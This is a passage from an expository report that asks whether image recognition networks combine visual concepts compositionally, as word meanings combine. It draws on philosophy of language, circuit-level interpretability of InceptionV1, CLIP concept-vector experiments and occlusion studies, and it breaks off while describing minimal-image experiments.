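# Compositionality in image recognition networks: do visual concepts combine the way word meanings do?

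## How word meanings combine, and what an image recogniser computes

A system is compositional if the content of a whole depends only on the contents of its parts and how they are combined. The idea comes from the study of language. Someone who knows what "red" and "balloon" mean, and how English attaches an adjective to a noun, can understand "red balloon" without having met the phrase before. Philosophers and linguists have long debated how compositional human languages are, and since the 1980s cognitive scientists have debated whether artificial neural networks could be compositional too.

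The same question arises for image recognition networks. Such a network, or recogniser, takes an image and returns scores for a set of classes or descriptions, such as "balloon" or "fire engine". A photograph, like a phrase, has parts in some arrangement, but the network's response to the whole photograph may not depend in any orderly way on its responses to the parts. Experimenters can test whether it does by hiding parts of a picture, moving them, or putting familiar parts together in new combinations. The results they should expect depend on how word meanings combine, which is less simple than phrases like "red balloon" suggest.

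### The principle of compositionality

On the formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the expression means. Pelletier, in *Semantic Compositionality*, uses the mathematician's word "function": the meaning of the whole is a function of the meanings of the parts and of the way the syntax puts them together. A function returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. So for a grammatical rule F that joins two expressions, there has to be an operation G on meanings such that

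m(F(e₁, e₂)) = G(m(e₁), m(e₂)),

where m assigns each expression its meaning. On the left one joins the words first and then takes the meaning of the phrase. On the right one takes the meanings of the words and joins those. In a compositional language both routes end in the same place.

For "red balloon", let the meaning of "balloon" be the set of all balloons and the meaning of "red" the set of all red things. F puts the adjective in front of the noun, and G takes the intersection of the two sets, so something is a red balloon exactly when it is both red and a balloon. The Gradient's *How to Stop Worrying About Compositionality* treats "sleeping dogs" the same way, as the overlap of the dogs with the sleeping things. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn point out this pattern in "brown cow". They observe that it holds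 for a very large range of phrases, which suggests a general rule rather than a long list of separately learned facts.

The principle also implies that replacing a word with a synonym must not change the meaning of the whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* uses the example of "Sally perspires" and "Sally sweats", which pass this test. "Kicked the bucket" fails because it can mean "died", while "kicked the pail" cannot. Speakers have to learn such idioms whole, as they learn single words.

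Intersection is only one way for meanings to combine. A large mouse is an animal but not a large animal, as it would have to be if "large" stood for a fixed set of large things. Similarly, Pelletier notes that a talented violinist who is also a linguist need not be a talented linguist. The usual remedy is to treat the adjective's meaning as a function that takes the noun's meaning and returns a subset of it, so that "large" applied to mice returns the mice that are large for mice. Colour words may need the same treatment, with "red" meaning roughly "red for a thing of that kind", because the red of red hair is not the red of red wine or of a red grapefruit. "Red balloon" looks like a plain intersection because red balloons happen to be red in the most ordinary way.

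A fake gun is not a gun, so "fake gun" does not pick out a subset of guns. The word "fake" has to keep what guns look like and cancel what they are for, and a bare list of the world's guns does not contain that information. The noun must therefore contribute more than the set of its instances.

None of these adjectives violates the principle, since G may be any function, but this permissiveness is a weakness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary scheme in which "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "Le chat aboie" that the cat dances, and "Le chat pue" that the skunk eats. Even here, the list itself is a function from parts to wholes. A language without synonyms satisfies the principle automatically, because no substitution could reveal a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reviews formal results showing that a theorist who is free to choose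 the meanings can recode any assignment of meanings as a compositional one.

The claim is therefore informative only if word meanings are fixed in advance and the rule for combining them is one that a finite speaker can compute and apply to phrases she has never met. Similarly, an image recogniser in ordinary use returns the same scores for the same pixels, so its output is trivially a function of the picture's parts and their positions. That description is informative only once someone has specified what the parts are and what counts as the content of each.

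### Systematicity, productivity and the case against networks

The main evidence that languages are compositional is that their speakers show productivity and systematicity. Productivity is the ability to understand and produce an open-ended range of new expressions from a finite vocabulary. Any reader of English can understand the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sentence about a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn appearing on television, though hardly anyone has seen it before. Systematicity means that people who can use some combinations of parts can also use other combinations of the same parts. For example, a speaker who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" will generally understand "the dog is awake".

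Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by contrasting knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A traveller can memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can also say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn rested their 1988 case on this observation because it is more modest than a claim about infinitely many sentences, which a sceptic can reject because nobody ever utters infinitely many. Their target was connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units that pass activity to one another along weighted connections. Today's image recognisers descend from the same family of networks.

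Fodor and Pylyshyn's first premise is that thought is as systematic as language. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They extend this to animals. It would be odd, they say, to find an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but cannot, with any training, learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They admit that this is an empirical question but say they would bet that animals' thought is systematic too.

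The second premise is that combinable symbols explain this fact. Suppose the thought that John loves the girl consists of symbols for John, loving and the girl, arranged in a structure with places for the lover and the loved. Then anyone who can think this already has all the materials for the thought that the girl loves John. The explanation also requires that each symbol contribute about the same meaning wherever it occurs. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this compositionality, and on their account systematicity extends only as far as compositionality does.

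The third premise concerns networks that lack such symbols. Such a network might encode "John loves the girl" by switching on three features: John-as-lover, loving, and girl-as-beloved. The reverse thought requires two different features, girl-as-lover and John-as-beloved. Nothing in the network relates John-as-lover more closely to John-as-beloved than to an unrelated feature such as "has a handle", so the network could be able to represent one thought but not the other. Training does not guarantee that it can represent both, because training adjusts the connections according to the statistics of the examples, which may contain one combination far more often than the reverse.

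From these premises they conclude that the mind, at the level of its thoughts, is not a connectionist network, though a network might still implement a system of symbols. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, states the resulting challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, but if they explain it by building a language of thought out of network parts, they have not offered an alternative to the language of thought.

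Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that a network can behave systematically, since networks can realise virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs. They object that connectionist theory gives no reason to expect such behaviour. One reply is that a network may learn it anyway. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists a series of models that their designers or others had put forward as proof of this within a few years of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and adds that it was generally unclear whether they proved it.

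*Systematicity* describes simulations in which two widely used kinds of network generalised less than human subjects did, while a third kind, tensor networks, overcame this limitation. But tensor networks are designed to support relational processing, so a defender of symbols could also cite their success as evidence.

Hill gives a stronger form of the reply in *Why composition is DALL-E's strength, not its weakness*, which discusses an early OpenAI program that drew pictures from written descriptions. The program produced a convincing hedgehog made of lettuce but did worse with a green cube on a red cube on a blue cube. Hill concedes that it was not very systematic, but argues that networks become more so through repeated practice on problems that require it, especially when training contrasts right answers with carefully chosen wrong ones. He suspects that people, too, owe some of their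 systematicity to schooling and to years of handling objects.

Language models have since made the reply harder to dismiss. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they seem to learn partially compositional analyses just from training to imitate text. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether they have anything like a compositional semantics. It points out that if they don't, competence with new sentences is possible without one, and the classic arguments lose some of their force.

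The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also distinguishes outcome compositionality from process compositionality. A system has the first if its outputs relate to its inputs as a compositional system's would, and the second if it carries out the corresponding steps internally. The 1988 argument concerns what a theory of networks gives us reason to expect. Finding out whether a particular trained network has either property, and for which combinations, requires testing that network.

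### Typical examples and background knowledge

People are not perfectly systematic either. To show that nobody knows how far the generalisation extends, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of whether a speaker who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" must also understand "within a watch". Similarly, someone can know what a natural disaster and a wine selection are without having any idea what natural selection is.

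A deeper difficulty comes from the psychology of concepts. People asked to think of a fish tend to come up with something like a trout, and people asked to think of a pet tend to come up with a dog or a cat. A guppy is a poor example of either, but an excellent example of a pet fish. Intersecting the set of pets with the set of fish correctly includes guppies, but it doesn't capture how typical they are of pet fish. No general rule for combining the typical pet with the typical fish will produce the guppy. The same is true of typical features, since living in a bowl is typical of pet fish but not of pets or fish in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with "green fish", which are fairly rare even though neither green things nor fish are rare.

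What is typical of a phrase cannot be computed from what is typical of its parts. Philosophers who hold that language is compositional usually take this as evidence that word meanings are not typical examples, because they think people understand a new phrase by computing its meaning from its parts. Someone who thinks concepts do depend on typical examples can instead conclude that much human thinking with concepts is not compositional.

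The choice matters for recognisers because a network trained on labelled photographs has no definition of "fish" to work from. It learns something closer to a summary of how fish look in the photographs, which is much nearer to the typical example than to the set. If its score for "pet fish" does not follow from its scores for "pet" and "fish", it departs from the logician's rule in a case where human judgements of typicality do too.

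Noun compounds pose a different problem, because the relation between the two nouns varies. A honey bee makes honey, a mountain lodge is in the mountains, a wine hangover is caused by wine, and a college town has a college. Hill uses these examples to argue that no known procedure takes two word meanings and returns the right combination; people draw on what they know of bees, alcohol and towns. Context can matter too. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a children's party, "the dog spoon" may be the spoon with a dog painted on it or the one that the dogs have been licking. Context can even change what "small elephant" means, as in a story Pelletier cites about monsters the size of King Kong, where an elephant of ordinary size counts as small.

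Defenders of compositionality have two standard answers. They can say that "dog spoon" has a single vague meaning, a spoon somehow connected with dogs, and that listeners guess the rest. This preserves the rule but makes meanings so vague that word order almost stops mattering. If some paper is connected with a toilet, then the toilet is connected with the paper, so the existence of toilet paper would imply that there are paper toilets, which it doesn't. Or they can suppose that the phrase contains a silent element standing for whatever relation the context supplies. That is coherent, but whether English contains such elements is an empirical question, and it may not.

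Strict compositionality is therefore best treated as an idealisation with some well-understood exceptions and some disputed ones, so a recogniser can violate it and still match what people do with words. We have to compare the two case by case. "Red balloon" is a fairer test than "honey bee" because almost everyone agrees on what "red" and "balloon" contribute to the meaning of the phrase.

### From pixels to a label

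An image reaches the recogniser as a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. The network passes these through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies a simple non-linear operation to the results, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The non-linear operation allows the effect of one region on the output to depend on what is in another. Without it, all the layers together would compute only one large weighted sum, in which each pixel's contribution would not depend on the other pixels.

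The numbers inside the network are called features, and a high value usually means that some pattern is present. Features in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, while features in later layers tend to respond to textures and larger shapes such as wheels or eyes. Near the end, the network has condensed the picture into a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand features, called its internal vector. A final layer turns this vector into one raw score per class.

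An operation called softmax then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If class i has raw score zᵢ, its share is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a recogniser has only three classes and gives "balloon" a raw score of 5, "kite" 3 and "lamp" 1. The shares are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the top label is "balloon". During training, engineers show the network images with known labels, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the share of the correct class. This procedure does not require the "balloon" score to depend only on the balloon itself. If balloons in the training photographs usually appear against the sky, a blue background may also raise the score.

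Softmax makes each class's share depend on every class's raw score, which complicates any experiment on parts of a picture. Suppose covering a corner of the picture lowers the raw score for "kite" from 3 to 0 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The share of "balloon" rises from 0.87 to about 0.98, although the evidence for a balloon has not changed. The top label is cruder still, because it can stay the same after a large drop in the winning score and change after a tiny one if two classes were nearly level. So the level of detail at which one reads the output matters. In this report, a recogniser's verdict is what it reports for an image or a piece of one, which may be the label, the score or the internal vector. Two pictures that share a label can differ widely in score and internal vector.

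Image recognisers differ in how they combine information from different regions of a picture. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. A feature in the first layer therefore depends on only a few neighbouring pixels. Each later layer combines neighbouring features from the previous layer, so deeper features depend on larger regions of the image.

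A vision transformer first cuts the image into a regular grid of patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image, for example, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for its position. In every layer, an operation called attention then updates each vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. Opposite corners of the image can therefore affect each other from the first layer on.

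Image-text models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pair an image network of either design with a text network. Training on captioned pictures moves each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a picture, the user writes candidate descriptions, and the model picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. The user can therefore choose any set of classes and describe them with phrases. A recogniser with a fixed list that includes "balloon" but no colours has no output for "red balloon", whereas CLIP can score both "a photo of a red balloon" and "a photo of a balloon".

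## What counts as a part of an image

A sentence is already divided into words, which grammar groups into phrases, but an image reaches a recognition network without such divisions. To find out whether the network's classification of an image depends on how it classifies the image's parts, researchers must first decide what the parts are.

The ordinary notion of a part is too broad for studying compositionality, even in sentences. Nefdt (2020), in *A Puzzle concerning Compositionality in Machines*, starts from three formal properties of parts: nothing is a part of itself, no two things are parts of each other, and a part of a part is also a part of the whole. In "a man walked into the room", both "man walked" and "into the room" meet these conditions, but only "into the room" behaves as a unit. A speaker can move it to the front of the sentence, whereas moving "man walked" there produces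 gibberish. Linguists call units that pass such tests constituents. Even some constituents, such as the "it" in "it is raining", add nothing to the meaning. Nefdt therefore counts something as a meaningful part only if it plays a significant role in determining the meaning of the whole expression.

The problem is worse for images, because a picture cut into 196 patches contains 2¹⁹⁶ sets of patches, or about 10⁵⁹, and nearly all of them are parts in the formal sense. Composition requires a much shorter list of parts, each with content that stays roughly the same from one picture to the next.

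### Patches, object parts, attributes and features

Patches are the easiest parts to work with. Their borders come from the grid, so an experimenter can cover, move or swap patches without deciding what they show. But the borders are unrelated to what is in the scene, and aiming the camera slightly to the left would change what every patch contains. A patch from the middle of a red balloon may be a plain red square that could equally well come from a fire engine or a tomato. A patch is often more like a letter than a word. The "b" in "balloon" helps to determine which word it is but means nothing by itself.

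Object parts, such as a wheel or a beak, are closer to words. People can recognise a beak on many different birds, and they have a name for it. But somebody has to outline each part, and parts like a neck or a shoulder have no obvious boundary. A recogniser trained only on whole photographs and their labels also won't necessarily divide a bird as people do. It might rely on stripes that run across the wing and tail.

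Attributes such as colour and shape correspond most directly to adjectives, but they don't occupy separate regions of an image. An experimenter can't cut out a balloon's colour and leave its shape, so to vary one attribute alone they have to repaint the object or generate a new picture. Attributes also come in sets of alternatives. An object can be both red and a cube, but not both red all over and green all over, so any rule for combining attributes has to treat "red" and "cube" differently from "red" and "green".

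The last candidates are the recogniser's internal features, which are parts of the computation and not of the picture. Their clear advantage is that the network computes its classification from them. Their content is harder to establish, because it can reasonably be defined either by which images make a feature high or by which class scores the feature raises. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* combines the two definitions in a map of the network InceptionV1. The map averages groups of similar internal vectors, shows an image of what each average responds to, and labels it with the class it most supports. Some of the images show watery backgrounds. A feature that responds to water could raise the score for a sea animal without responding to any animal. Its content would then be "water" on the first definition and evidence for that animal on the second.

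### Fodor's argument from pictures

Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that networks explain systematicity. Fodor later proposed the Picture Principle, according to which every part of a picture of something is a picture of a part of that thing. However someone cuts up a photograph of a balloon over a harbour, each piece shows some of the balloon, the sky or the water. The principle therefore seems to rule out any special list of pieces that alone count as an image's parts.

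Sentences divide into parts differently from images. Most ways of cutting up a sentence produce strings like "man walked" that are not constituents, and even a genuine constituent need not stand for a part of what the whole describes. Kevin Lande's *Compositionality in perception* (2024) gives the example of "the 16th President of the United States", which refers to Abraham Lincoln. The phrase contains the words "the United States", but the United States is not a part of Lincoln.

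One can argue from this contrast that images do not compose as language does. Every region of a picture represents a region of the scene, so no way of dividing the picture is better than any other. Linguistic composition requires a privileged division, because only constituents contribute meanings to the whole.

The Picture Principle is plausible for regions, but the same data can be divided in other ways. The red values of all the pixels make up a third of the numbers in a colour image, and they show one aspect of the whole scene rather than a part of it. If someone regards colour and shape as the parts of an image, those parts are not regions either. The principle does not cover parts of this kind.

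The inference from "every region pictures something" to "no division is privileged" is weaker. Any stretch of a speech recording records a stretch of the utterance, just as any region of a photograph pictures something. Speakers often run words together, so the recording may have no gaps between them, but the words are still privileged parts for a listener who knows the language. Similarly, a visual system could treat some regions of a photograph as units even though none is privileged in the photograph itself. Lande cites evidence that human vision does this. Cohen and Singh found in 2007 that people were more sensitive to changes in the bumps of an outline (the stretches between its deepest dents) than to changes in its other stretches.

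Composition does seem to require a privileged way of dividing a whole into parts, since merely being a part has little to do with meaning. But that division may belong to the system that interprets the picture rather than to the picture itself. If so, Fodor's principle shows only that a photograph has no grammar of its own, and a recogniser may still have one.

Lande accepts a weaker conclusion, that perception may be compositional without composing in the way language does. In English, "rectangular" and "upright" are both adjectives and can fill the same positions in a sentence. On one account of visual memory that Lande discusses, the representation of an object has a slot for shape and another for orientation, and neither value can go into the other's slot. Speakers can also keep adding nouns to their language, whereas the basic dimensions of vision are probably fixed. Lande also finds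 no evidence that perception has explicit counterparts of "not", "or" and "if". So a recogniser could reliably combine red and round and still have no representation corresponding to "a balloon that is not red".

### Lande's three questions

Lande defines a compositional representation much as linguists do, and breaks the definition into three questions: what the elementary constituents are, how they join, and how the content of the whole depends on their contents and the way they are joined. For "red balloon", the answers are the two words, the combination of an adjective with a noun, and the rule of intersection. For a whole system, the answers are a vocabulary, a grammar and a set of rules for meaning.

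On this view, the claim that a system is compositional makes no predictions by itself, because it states only that some set of answers exists. Particular answers do make predictions, as Lande shows by comparing theories of how people represent the outline of an object.

One theory represents the outline of a hand as a series of outward-curving segments, with a boundary at each deep dent, so that a finger can be a segment. Each constituent of this representation describes the curvature, skew and size of one segment. The constituents form a closed sequence, in which neighbours represent neighbouring stretches of the outline. Two segments can be neighbours only if one continues the other reasonably smoothly. The whole sequence represents the shape that has all these segments in that order.

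A rival theory uses a Fourier code, which describes the whole outline as a sum of waves. If s is the distance travelled along an outline of total length L, the curvature at s is

κ(s) = a₀ + Σₙ aₙ cos(2πns/L + φₙ).

The number a₀ is the average curvature, and each other constituent gives the size aₙ and starting position φₙ of one wave, from the coarsest to the finest. Adding up the waves gives the shape. This code is compositional by Lande's definition, since its constituents and the way they combine determine its content. But none of its constituents stands for a finger, because every wave runs around the entire hand.

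In the segment theory, lengthening the thumb changes the thumb's constituent but can leave those for the other fingers as they were, whereas in the Fourier code it can affect every wave. Experimenters can therefore test whether some parts of the encoding keep their values while others vary. Lande reports that experiments in which people adapted to particular curves, or saw them masked, point to separate encoding for separate parts of an outline. He takes this, together with the work on bumps, to support segments over a global code.

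Another test relies on the fact that a representation cannot occur without its constituents. If people represented outlines as chains of tiny straight edges, disturbing the edges should make shapes harder to tell apart. But experiments have found that people still tell shapes apart well when the edges vary, as long as the overall curvature is preserved, and do worse when the curvature is disturbed. So edges may help the visual system find a shape without being parts of its representation of the shape.

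These experiments tested people, and Lande's broader case for composition in vision relies heavily on the fact that most theories in the field assume it. That assumption has been productive but could still be wrong, and Lande allows that some perceptual representations may be unstructured templates. He also does not infer that image recognition networks work as people do. He observes that many of them seem to do without composition, but that nothing about deep networks excludes it, and researchers can run the same kinds of test on them.

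Two of his cautions matter for such tests. First, constituents need not be perfectly independent. The visual system may represent two segments as better aligned once it has joined them into one outline, so an effect of context is not enough to refute composition. Second, a task may require only some of the available structure. A recogniser could represent a balloon's colour, outline and string separately but choose the label "balloon" from the outline alone, so its labels would reveal little about how it represents the colour and string.

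### Nefdt's puzzle about hidden layers

Lande assumes in the first question that an investigator can find the constituents. Nefdt doubts that this is possible for a network's hidden layers, the ones between the input and the output. He derives two requirements from the principle of compositionality. First, if the meanings of the parts determine the meaning of the whole, there must be meaningful parts. Second, to work out the meaning of the whole from its parts, one must be able to identify the meaningful parts, though one need not know beforehand what each of them means.

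These requirements apply differently to different kinds of compositionality. Nefdt adds state compositionality to outcome and process compositionality. A structure has state compositionality if it divides into meaningful parts, however it came about. He adapts a story about a child, Arthur, who knows that people say "rain is falling" when it is raining. Arthur learned the sentence as a block, so he did not build its meaning from the words. The sentence still divides into words, and Arthur may notice that it does, but he cannot use them to understand "this apple is falling".

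Nefdt argues that we can observe a trained network's outcomes but cannot establish either of the other two properties. The designers know the layout of the layers and chose the mathematical operations, but they don't know which pieces of the input, or which combinations of internal values, function as meaningful parts. Each layer also takes its input from the one before, so the uncertainty grows with depth. Nefdt thinks tests on new combinations do not resolve this, because a system can produce compositional outputs without meaningful parts, or have such parts and still not produce the expected outputs.

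Nefdt directs the puzzle at networks that process language. He suggests that it may not arise for image recognition, because visual perception need not be compositional even in people. But a footnote in his paper credits the philosopher Zoltán Szabó with an argument that human visual perception is compositional. According to this argument, people systematically make sense of scenes they have never seen before, and the best explanation is that they rely on a scene's smallest interpretable parts and the way those parts are combined. This is the argument from productivity and systematicity, applied to vision. Anyone who accepts it, or who claims that a recogniser composes visual concepts, has to answer Nefdt's question about the parts.

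The puzzle supports a weaker conclusion than some of Nefdt's wording suggests. He writes that networks respect neither requirement, but his evidence concerns what modellers can identify, and networks may have parts that nobody has identified. He also argues that a part would have no stable value because training keeps readjusting the connections. This is a problem when studying a network while it learns, but in ordinary use a trained network's weights stay fixed, so researchers can examine them at length.

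Nefdt proposes two approaches. Researchers can remove a component and measure what changes, as neuroscientists do when they study brain damage. However, networks can recover from the loss with further training, sometimes after a single pass through the data. Researchers can also train networks of different designs on the same data and look for structure they all share. A third approach is to examine the connections directly.

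### Curves, wheels and cars inside a network

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, did this with InceptionV1, a convolutional network for classifying photographs. They treat features as the basic units of a network and study circuits, which are small groups of features together with the weights that connect them. If fᵢ(p) is the value of an earlier feature i at position p, a later feature has the value

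max(0, Σ wᵢ(p) fᵢ(p) + b),

where the sum runs over earlier features and nearby positions, and b is a constant. A positive weight wᵢ(p) means that finding feature i at position p raises the later feature, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. Because every position has its own weight, the formula can take account of where the parts are as well as which parts are present.

Their most thorough example is a family of features that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. When the researchers generated images to maximize these features' responses, the images contained curves. The photographs that produced the strongest responses also contained curves in the expected orientation. As the researchers rotated such a photograph, one feature's response fell and the response of the next feature in the family rose. Artificial drawings of straight lines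 and sharp corners produced little response.

The weights show how the network builds these features. Much of the input comes from earlier features that respond to lines and simpler curves. Where an earlier curve feature connects to a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the path of the curve, so the later feature responds strongly to a series of small curves in the right places. *Curve Circuits* (2021) also rebuilt the mechanism by hand. The hand-made features responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, which would be unlikely if the researchers had misread the weights.

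All three of Lande's questions have answers for curves. The constituents are smaller curves and lines, the weights join them at particular positions, and the result represents a longer curve. The evidence also concerns the steps of the computation, so it bears on process compositionality, which Nefdt considered out of reach.

Recognition needs richer concepts than curves. Olah and colleagues report that the same network builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows, and a dog-head detector from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The features that make up the car detector correspond to what people would also call parts of a car.

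The same constituents can combine in different ways, depending on the constant b. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a wheel and a window each contribute 1 to a car feature. If b is −1.5, the two together give 0.5 and either alone gives 0, so the feature requires both, roughly "wheel and window". If b is −0.5, either part alone activates the feature, roughly "wheel or window". Olah and colleagues report finding circuits that implement both kinds of logic, as well as "one or the other but not both".

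Other features in the same network are harder to match to a single concept. One neuron, the smallest unit of a layer, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers could find no common property, and generated images showed feline eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a symbol to contribute about the same meaning wherever it occurs, which this neuron does not do. Connections between such neurons make the problem worse. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight has to represent 25 possible relations between them.

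Olah and colleagues suspect that networks store features this way because they have more features than neurons, and so spread some features over many neurons. The researchers therefore define a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, which may or may not be a single neuron. This definition preserves the idea of stable parts, but a layer has infinitely many directions, so researchers cannot list them all as they can neurons and need a method for picking out the meaningful ones.

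Researchers disagree about how far the tidy cases extend. *Zoom In* presents its general claims as speculative and acknowledges that the team had only begun to understand a single network. A few well-understood circuits cannot show that most of a network works the same way, and even the curve circuit contains many small weights whose purpose the researchers do not know. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, says the field is divided over whether networks' internal representations consist of meaningful features at all. Some sceptics think that networks respond mainly to textures and local patterns. A detector for the texture of fur would be active in most photographs of dogs, so it could be hard to distinguish from a dog detector using the photographs alone.

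### When extracted concepts fail to combine

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, examined methods for finding meaningful directions and asked whether the directions combine. They worked with the internal vectors that CLIP, the image-text model described earlier, assigns to pictures. A concept such as "white bird" is a direction in the same space, and an image expresses the concept to the degree that its vector points that way. If R(c) is the vector for concept c, two concepts combine when

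R(c₁ and c₂) = w₁R(c₁) + w₂R(c₂)

for some positive weights w₁ and w₂. In words, the vector for "small white bird" should be a weighted sum of the vectors for "small bird" and "white bird".

One common way to find concept vectors is principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. Applied to photographs of birds, PCA produced one direction whose best matches were white birds and another whose best matches were small birds. The best matches for the sum of the two were not small white birds, even though each direction looked like a good concept on its own.

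An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each photograph is described by three numbers, each 1 for yes or −1 for no, for whether the bird is white, whether it is small, and whether the background is sky. Suppose also that the "white" direction found by some method measures white plus sky, and the "small" direction measures small plus sky. The best matches for the first are white birds against the sky, and for the second small birds against the sky, so a person looking at them would approve both names. But the sum of the two directions measures white plus small plus twice the sky, because each direction includes the sky once. A small white bird on a branch then scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, the same as a large dark bird against the sky, at −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. A large white bird against the sky scores 2, higher than either.

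Stein and colleagues tested whether CLIP's vectors could support combination at all by building reference concepts from labelled pictures. They used one set of computer-generated images of single objects in three colours and three shapes, and another of bird photographs in three colours and three sizes. Each concept's vector was an average over the images showing it. For example, the vector for "red" in the first set was the average over all images of red objects. They then checked how well a linear model could pick out a combination, such as red spheres, from an image's scores on the single concepts. A result of 1 means that every image with the combination ranked above every image without it.

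| How the concept vectors were found | Coloured shapes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over labelled images | 1.000 | 0.808 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 |
| Clustering (k-means) | 0.834 | 0.651 |
| New method of Stein and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.648 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that CLIP represents these concepts in a reasonably compositional way and that existing methods fail to find the right vectors. The results for coloured shapes support the first claim (the paper's text gives the top score there as 0.971, which doesn't change this). They support the second less, because PCA, an existing method, scores almost perfectly. With birds, every automatic method, including the new one, scores well below the labelled averages, which themselves reach only 0.808. The new method does slightly worse than PCA. Some of the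 difficulty with photographs may therefore come from CLIP's representation of birds, or from the labels, rather than from the search for directions.

The labelled averages also show what helps concepts combine. After subtracting the overall average from the vectors, the researchers measured the cosines of the angles between concepts. A cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Colours and shapes lay nearly at right angles, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.19. Moving in the "red" direction therefore barely changes the score for "sphere", which is the independence that Lande expects of separate constituents. Different colours had cosines of about −0.5. This value is not very informative, because subtracting the overall average forces the vectors for three equally common colours to sum to zero, and three vectors of equal length that sum to zero always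 have cosines of −0.5.

PCA makes all its directions perpendicular, so it cannot represent red and green as alternatives on a single dimension of colour. Clustering allows such alternatives but does not separate colour from shape. The new method looks for a small set of dimensions in which the images fall into clear groups, takes the centres of the groups as concepts, removes those dimensions and repeats the process. On the coloured shapes, its vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.992 with the labelled averages, compared with 0.580 for PCA. In bird photographs, it found a concept that nobody had labelled, birds in people's hands. Adding "white birds" to this concept retrieved images of white birds in hands. The researchers named the concepts after looking at the best-matching images, so examples like this illustrate the method more than they test it.

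In Nefdt's terms, these results concern states. They show that CLIP's final vector for a plain coloured object can be divided into a part for colour and a part for shape. To show that CLIP also computed the two parts separately and then joined them, we would need evidence about its weights, like the evidence that exists for curves.

Addition is also a very limited way of joining parts. Stein and colleagues point out that it cannot produce the meaning of "hot dog" from "hot" and "dog". It also gives the same result however the parts are grouped, so it cannot distinguish a car that is both small and blue from a blue car that is small for a blue car. A recogniser that combined concepts only by addition could therefore handle "red balloon" but not "large mouse".

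## Occlusion experiments and sudden failures

Researchers can also study how a recogniser combines parts without examining its internal vectors, by hiding part of an image and seeing how the output changes. Recognition sometimes declines gradually as less of an object remains visible, but sometimes it collapses when a narrow strip of the picture is hidden. Both people and networks show such collapses, though usually for different pieces of a picture.

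### How an occlusion experiment works

The experimenter records the recogniser's score for the correct class on the intact image, covers a region, usually with a black or grey square, and records the score again. If s(x) is the score for image x, and x₋A is the same image with region A covered, the effect of covering A is

s(x) − s(x₋A).

Covering one part of a picture at a time with a square, and recording the network's score each time, produces a map of the regions that matter most to the score. Using larger squares, or more of them, shows how recognition declines as less of the picture is visible. A sudden failure is a large drop in recognition after a small change in what is visible, so the experimenter has to measure both changes.

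The effect of covering one region depends on which other regions are visible. Suppose a recogniser gives a picture of a fire engine a score of 0.9. Covering only the ladder or only the flashing light leaves the score at 0.9, but covering both lowers it to 0.1. Because the map shows the effect of covering each part alone, it would mark both as irrelevant, although together they account for most of the score.

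LIME, a popular method for explaining a recogniser's answers, hides many random sets of regions instead. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score based on which regions were visible, and treats each region's weight as its importance. This would give both the ladder and the light some weight, but a weighted sum cannot express that either one alone is enough.

### The smallest pieces that people can recognise

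The best-known experiment of this kind, which Shimon Ullman and colleagues published in 2016 as *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, tested people. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, 2019) describes the procedure. Participants first saw a whole object. If at least half of them named it correctly, the researchers tested slightly smaller pieces of it, and kept cutting any piece that people still recognised. The search ended when people could recognise a piece but none of the smaller pieces cut from it. Such a piece is called a minimal image, and may be only about 10 by 10 pixels.

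This procedure guarantees that recognition falls below one half at the last step, but the drop could be as small as from 51% to 49%. The important finding was that the drop was sharp. After a slight change in the size or position of the visible region, most people no longer knew what they were looking at.

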